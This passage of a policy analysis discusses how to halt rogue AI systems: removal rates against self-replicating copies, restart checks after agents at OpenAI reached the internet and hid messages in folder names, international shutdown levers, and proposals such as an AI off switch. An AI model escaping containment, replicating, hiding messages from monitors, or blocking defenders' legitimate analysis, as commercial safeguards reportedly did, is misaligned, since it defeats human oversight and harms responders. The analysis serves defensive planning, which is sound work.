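Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as a group of trading agents interacting too fast for people to follow. Accidental incidents need automatic circuit breakers that can be reset quickly, like a stock exchange's trading halt. For adversarial incidents, responders need to escalate deliberately and keep the measures in place until they have verified the result.

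When responders escalate step by step, the pause after each measure gives an adversarial system time to prepare for the next one. Responders can shorten these pauses by preparing the next lever while they use the current one. For example, a utility crew could wait at the substation while the developer tries to withdraw the model.

### When removal keeps up with copying

If a system has already spread, people have to remove its copies faster than it makes new ones to halt it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that an agent can practically persist once it replicates faster than that.

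A simple model shows how much responders would have to remove. Suppose the number of copies doubles every *D* hours, and at the end of every round of *T* hours responders remove a share *r* of all the copies that exist. One round multiplies the number of copies by

2^(*T*/*D*) × (1 − *r*).

The number falls only if this is less than 1, which means that

*r* > 1 − 2^(−*T*/*D*).

If responders remove copies every 12 hours and the copies double every 24 hours, the number of copies grows by a factor of about 1.41 between rounds, so responders must remove more than 29% in each round to reduce the total. If the copies double every 6 hours, the number quadruples between rounds, and responders must remove more than 75%.

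| Copies double every | Share to remove, 1-hour rounds | 12-hour rounds | 24-hour rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3% | 29% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 11% | 75% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |

Removing copies only slightly faster than they replicate won't end an incident soon. If 100 copies double every 24 hours and responders remove half of them every 12 hours, the number halves each day, and the expected number falls below one after 14 rounds, or a week. If responders remove only 20% each round, the number doubles about every three days.

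Slow detection leaves many more copies to remove. OpenAI's agents had internet access for 11.5 days before the July 19 alert. A single copy that doubled daily for that long would become about 2,900 copies. At the removal rate in the example, each further day of delay adds a day to the cleanup.

The model assumes that copying continues at a steady rate, that every copy is equally easy to find and that removed copies stay removed. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for long. Responders will find the easiest copies first, so the share they remove may fall from round to round. They also won't know how many copies exist, so after removing 1,000 they couldn't tell whether that was 75% of the total or 5%. They would have to judge their progress by whether new sightings became rarer.

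The model also leaves out hardware limits. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could hold about a million copies of a trillion-parameter model. Starting from one copy, a system doubling every 6 hours would reach that number after 20 doublings, or five days. It would run out of machines it could rent or break into well before then. Smaller models could spread further.

If the copies all depend on one payment account or controller, disabling it could stop most of them in a single round. Responders can also slow the copying with identity checks at cloud companies or a temporary freeze on renting new accelerators. Either might stretch the doubling time from 6 hours to 24. To keep the number of copies from growing, responders would then have to remove 29% of them in each 12-hour round instead of 75%.

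METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that current agents inside leading AI developers could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. It expected the deployments' robustness to increase substantially within months.

### Shared services and the defenders' own tools

Hospitals, payment companies and emergency dispatchers may rent ordinary servers in the same data center as an AI developer. Closing all of the building's network ports would cut them off too, while stopping only the targeted accelerators might not affect them. An operator can reduce the harm by giving AI clusters separate network equipment and power feeds, so that staff can isolate or switch off those clusters and leave the rest of the data center running.

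If a halt would also cut off other customers at the site, responders need to know who they are. A hospital may manage on paper records for an hour but not for several days, and a payment company may have a second site but need time to switch to it. A warning could help both, but the AI system might also see it if it can read their email. The operator could arrange in advance to warn these customers by phone.

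This kind of preparation may also speed up the decision. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorize an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and recommends protecting food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power.

Responders may also depend on AI. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the attack log in hours, work that it says would usually take days. It now advises other defenders to test and prepare a model they can run themselves before an incident, because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its analysis.

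Withdrawing a model can have the same effect as those safeguards. Anthropic's suspension of Mythos 5 in June cut off the partners using it for cyber defense, and none regained access for two weeks. A backup model should therefore come from a different developer, run at a different site, and be able to work without the internet in case responders have to cut that too.

### What to check before restarting

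OpenAI's first attempt at a restart failed within two days. On July 6, it brought a rebuilt version of the compromised software server online. It had removed a shared credential and blocked the flaws that agents had used. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed that day, which suggested that the repair had worked. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 UTC on July 8 agents reached the internet by another route.

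The company had closed the old route without removing the conditions that led agents to look for one. Some agents were also running a model trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. On July 8 the agents found a new way to leave messages by hiding them in folder names. A restart check therefore has to cover the model's behavior as well as the flaw it last used.

OpenAI was stricter the second time. It rebuilt the compromised cluster, removed the software server from its research environment and at first denied all outbound network access. It moved the affected models' weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Each type of work now needs separate clearance to resume, and is subject to network access limits and extra monitoring.

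Servers often reload their programs automatically when power returns, so after a larger shutdown staff should disable automatic starts and lock the weights before turning the power back on. They can then restore power one hall at a time, with the outside network still disconnected, and watch what starts.

Before reconnecting the network, staff should replace every password and key the system could have read, even those it isn't known to have used. At OpenAI, that would include the 956 secrets. Staff should also rebuild compromised machines from clean software, since a search for hidden programs might miss one. They can limit the first connections to a few approved addresses and keep someone ready to close the ports again.

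Some uncertainty will remain after all these checks. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices that could restart when responders relax. Waiting for proof that none exist could keep a hospital offline indefinitely, so essential services may have to return first, on rebuilt machines that responders can cut off again separately.

Someone also needs the authority to approve the restart. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration. It would be safer to have someone outside the team whose work has stopped approve the restart, because that team has the most to gain from restarting early.

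## What the distribution of levers means for a multinational response

A government that wants to stop an AI system in another country usually needs help from that country's government or from a company that can reach the machines remotely. If the system has spread across countries, the government needs help from several others at once. How each government can help depends on whether it has power over the place where the machines are, the company that operates them or the factories that make their chips.

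### Host states, home states and chip-making states

The host state is the country where the machines are located. Its police can enter the building, and local companies supply the power and the network links, so it can stop the machines even if their owner objects. It has no such control over copies of the AI system that the same owner runs in other countries.

The home state is the country where the controlling company is based. Its government can order the company to suspend an account or withdraw a model, and the company can comply from its own offices wherever the machines are. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models from users in every country the same evening. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that hosting data and computing on French soil might help France negotiate with Washington but would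 not prevent the United States from cutting off American services.

A country can be strong in one of these roles and weak in the other. Liu and Turobov link Vietnamese companies to one position in the AI supply chain, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing.

Controls imposed by chip-making states would take longer to work. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Taiwan or the Netherlands could therefore cut off most of the supply of new chips. Chips already installed would keep running, because they do not yet have built-in licenses that the maker could refuse to renew.

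The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If all deliveries stopped and growth would otherwise have continued at that rate, then after *t* years the world would have

1 ÷ 3.3^*t*

of the capacity it would have had. After a week that is 98%, after seven months about half and after a year 30%. An embargo would do almost nothing during an emergency that lasts a few days. It would matter a great deal if governments wanted to keep a system from growing back over the following year, or to stop a country that had refused to cooperate from expanding.

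China is especially exposed to restrictions on chip exports, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. But chip-making states have reasons to hesitate before imposing them. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported in June that Taiwan was considering matching American restrictions. At the time, Taiwan did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime, and its leaders were uneasy about restricting the industry that had made its stock market the world's fifth largest.

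### An American cloud in Malaysia

Suppose a hospital in Japan logs an attack and traces it to an address belonging to an American cloud company. The machine is in a building in Johor, Malaysia, where Epoch AI lists two large AI sites. The cloud company owns the servers and a local operator runs the building. Japan itself can only filter the traffic, so it has to ask others to do anything more.

The cloud company can do the most because, once it has matched the address to an account, it can stop the machines without sending anyone to Johor. Malaysia's government can order the building's staff to cut the network and the power, or have the utility disconnect the building. The US government can order the cloud company to act.

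| Who declines | Who can still stop the machines | How fast | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The cloud company | Minutes | A fault in its control software |
| Malaysia | The cloud company | Minutes | If remote control fails, nobody may be able to enter the building |
| The cloud company | Malaysia, through the building's staff; the United States, by ordering the company | Minutes after the staff get the order; about eight hours if the US order goes as it did in June | The company contests the order |
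| The United States | The cloud company, if it chooses to; Malaysia | Minutes | Washington forbids the company to help |
| The cloud company and the United States | Malaysia | Minutes with the staff's help, up to two days through the grid alone | The company's software restarts the work in another country |
| All three | Nobody directly | | Other countries can only filter the site's traffic and withhold future chips |

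These times leave out the hours officials might spend deciding whether to believe Japan. Even so, the example is more hopeful than isolation by outside networks, in which every company has to act. Here either the cloud company or Malaysia can halt the machines alone. If each acts in time with probability 0.9, independently of the other, at least one of them does so

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

of the time. The second route matters more when a system has spread. With copies in five countries and only one route in each, responders would stop all five copies 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. With two routes in each country, they would succeed 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time.

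The two routes would not be fully independent, since a dispute between Washington and Kuala Lumpur could slow both. In some places there is only one route. If a Gulf government's own company owned the machines, the host state and the home state would be the same, and outsiders would have no other quick option if that state refused.

Responders may also be able to pressure the tenant, as Beijing could with ByteDance in Malaysia, but a tenant that has lost control of its AI agent may not be able to stop it.

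### The smallest groups that could reach most capacity

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, 10% is in China and 18% is everywhere else. The United States and China can therefore reach 82% of it within their own borders.

American companies also own machines abroad. The seven largest American owners held about 78% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Those companies presumably keep very little of it in China, so the US government, acting through them, and the Chinese government, acting on its own territory, could together reach roughly

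78% + 10% = 88%.

The true figure is probably a little higher, because the 78% leaves out the smaller American clouds and laboratories. In a May 2025 count of large computing clusters, Epoch AI similarly put about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in the United States and 15% in China. The two calculations share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also mix sales through 2026 with ownership at the end of 2025.

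| Group of states | Share on their territory | Share including machines their companies own abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | At least 78% |
| United States and China | 82% | About 88% |
| Every state except China | 90% | At least 90% |
| Every state except the United States | 28% | About 28% |

No group that leaves out the United States can reach even a third of capacity, and one that leaves out China can reach nine-tenths only if almost every other country joins. Adding an old supercomputing power such as Britain, Germany or Japan would help less than one might expect from its diplomatic weight, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes all three countries' roles in AI supercomputing as marginal.

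If the United States and China acted together, about 12% of the stock, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents, would remain out of reach. That is enough to run 120,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 20 H100-equivalents each. Governments also may not know where all the machines within their reach are. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database of AI sites covers 46% of the world's deployed capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Governments could fill many of the gaps by asking large owners for lists of their sites, but smugglers will not provide this information.

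### How blame changes the willingness to cooperate

American officials and analysts rehearsed an emergency of this kind in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, and their attitude to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months beginning in spring 2025 and described it that October. Fifty people took part, with 11 to 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations.

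Each run lasted two hours, and the players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread around the world and were taking control of factories, and their motives were unknown.

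During the first turn, players sketched a different response for each suspect. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first hours could rule out the response they would need a week later.

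In an incident, the evidence might implicate the wrong country. If an agent attacked from rented servers in Shanghai, the attacks would appear to come from Shanghai. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI did not connect an intrusion to OpenAI's agents until the ninth day after it began, even though they were willing to compare stolen credentials. Two governments that suspect each other would probably share less and take longer.

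Players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. One was to isolate data centers that might be compromised. This works well for a data center in Virginia, but cutting off one in Inner Mongolia from outside China could look to Beijing like part of an attack. Isolation is therefore a no-regret option only on a state's own territory, or where the host state has agreed to it beforehand.

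Once players knew a rogue AI was responsible, all four groups said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that officials had set up and used before any crisis. They also asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the confusion, but Beijing could read a deterrent move as a threat, which could undermine the cooperation.

The exercise is decent evidence about how American officials might think, but much weaker evidence about whether cooperation would work, because nobody played China. Players chose cooperation after the organizers told them for certain that an AI was to blame, and real officials may never be that sure.

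### Coercion and the search for independence

A lever that can stop a dangerous system abroad can also be used to stop a harmless one during a trade dispute. Governments that fear this have a reason to build their own computing capacity and models, and as they succeed, the lever can stop fewer systems. The June suspension shows how quickly this fear can arise.

The order had barred only foreign nationals from the two models. Two days later, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). He agreed that the models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, which he called a shared challenge, and did not object to restricting them as such. A halt that applied equally to Americans and foreigners might have met much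 less resistance in Brussels.

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected reactions to the suspension from across Europe. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe argued that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country's own AI capability was the central question for its national security. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, reported that the suspension also revived this debate in India.

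The French council treated the order as one of several such cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council still thought it unlikely that ordinary cloud hosting and office software would be cut off on a large scale or for long.

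These are mostly statements by individual politicians in the first few days, and some of those politicians already wanted more European technology. The EU's main program, a package for semiconductors, cloud computing and AI, isn't a reaction because the Commission published it on June 3, nine days before the suspension. One of its laws aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years, or 17% to 25% a year. Computing power would grow faster than that as chips improve, but the world's total has been more than tripling every year. American companies will therefore probably keep their hold over computing after the anger has faded.

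Their control over models could weaken much sooner. A customer can replace a closed American model with an open-weight one in days, and no developer can withdraw the replacement. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested to Nolan that Europe concentrate on smaller, more efficient models that run in smaller data centers. That may make economic sense, but it would give a rogue system more places to run and require responders to contact more data center owners.

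Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to reduce their dependence later. A government with an emergency lever therefore has some reason to save it for real emergencies and to explain each use to its allies.

Independence would have some advantages for a halt. A country that owns its data centers can shut them down without waiting for Washington, and has no reason to suspect a trade motive behind its own order. In the Johor example, though, local ownership would remove the American route to a shutdown and leave only the Malaysian one.

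### Four proposals for joint action

The least demanding proposal is to agree on contacts and practice using them. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers train regularly and set out how to escalate an incident, and that developers, government AI institutes and other departments coordinate better across borders. A duty officer in each country who could reach the main cloud companies, data center operators and telecom carriers would have been enough to get Japan's request to Johor. Joint drills could settle details in advance, such as what evidence Malaysia would accept and whether the company may act before Malaysia replies.

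Contacts give no government a new way to coerce another, which makes them easier to accept than any of the larger schemes. But they also bind nobody, so a host state can take the call and still refuse to act. The contacts need a backup that doesn't depend on the internet, since some RAND players feared that a rogue AI would have compromised ordinary communications.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building an "off switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. It could have several levels, so that officials could stop one type of activity without stopping everything. They name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities.

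Much depends on who has the authority to order a halt. Barnett and Scher suggest that a minimal version could cover only the United States, which would put about 72% of capacity within reach by location, without a treaty. Other countries would see this as a larger version of the June order. The Security Council would have more legitimacy, but any of its five permanent members could veto a halt, and one of them might be hosting the system. A coalition could agree in advance that any two members may order a short isolation and that a longer halt needs more votes, though nobody has drafted such a rule.

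Barnett and Scher leave most of these matters as research questions, including how to balance false alarms against missed emergencies and how to keep a misaligned AI from using the switch against other systems. They argue that a collectively enforced switch runs less risk of authoritarian control than one country's dominance would. The comparison seems right, but it depends on building collective enforcement, which is the hardest part.

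Their institute, MIRI, has a more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. Members would track down existing chips through supply records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

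The plan aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, but it would also remove much of the work of locating a rogue system. A single eight-chip Blackwell server would exceed the limit, since it is equivalent to about 20 H100s. But a private cluster of sixteen H100s would still be legal, and it could hold and run one copy of a trillion-parameter model.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the plan's drawbacks: lost benefits from more capable AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, possible leaks through inspections, and costs to industry and financial markets. They also say the political will does not exist today. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction will find these drawbacks small, but someone worried mainly about incidents like July's will find the plan far more than the problem requires.

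Smaller countries may also object to the agreement's leadership, since the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. In an interview that Nolan quotes, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned against a world in which two hegemons each control a part. A two-member council is practical because it matches the distribution of computing power almost exactly, but other countries might resent it for the same reason.

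Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the only one of the four with a diplomatic timetable. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would seek agreement on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

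The announcement describes no way to shut down a system across borders. But fast incident reports could help with attribution, as could Burnham's offer to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with other countries. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Negotiators could use the first guardrail to add emergency contacts and drills, so that a duty officer would be able to "step in".

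Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the effort needs the United States and China to take part, which is consistent with their share of computing capacity. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Beijing may doubt that, because Britain belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to counter Chinese AI development. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but not Malaysia, which hosts the machines in the Johor example, or Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, so a compact would need some way to include them.
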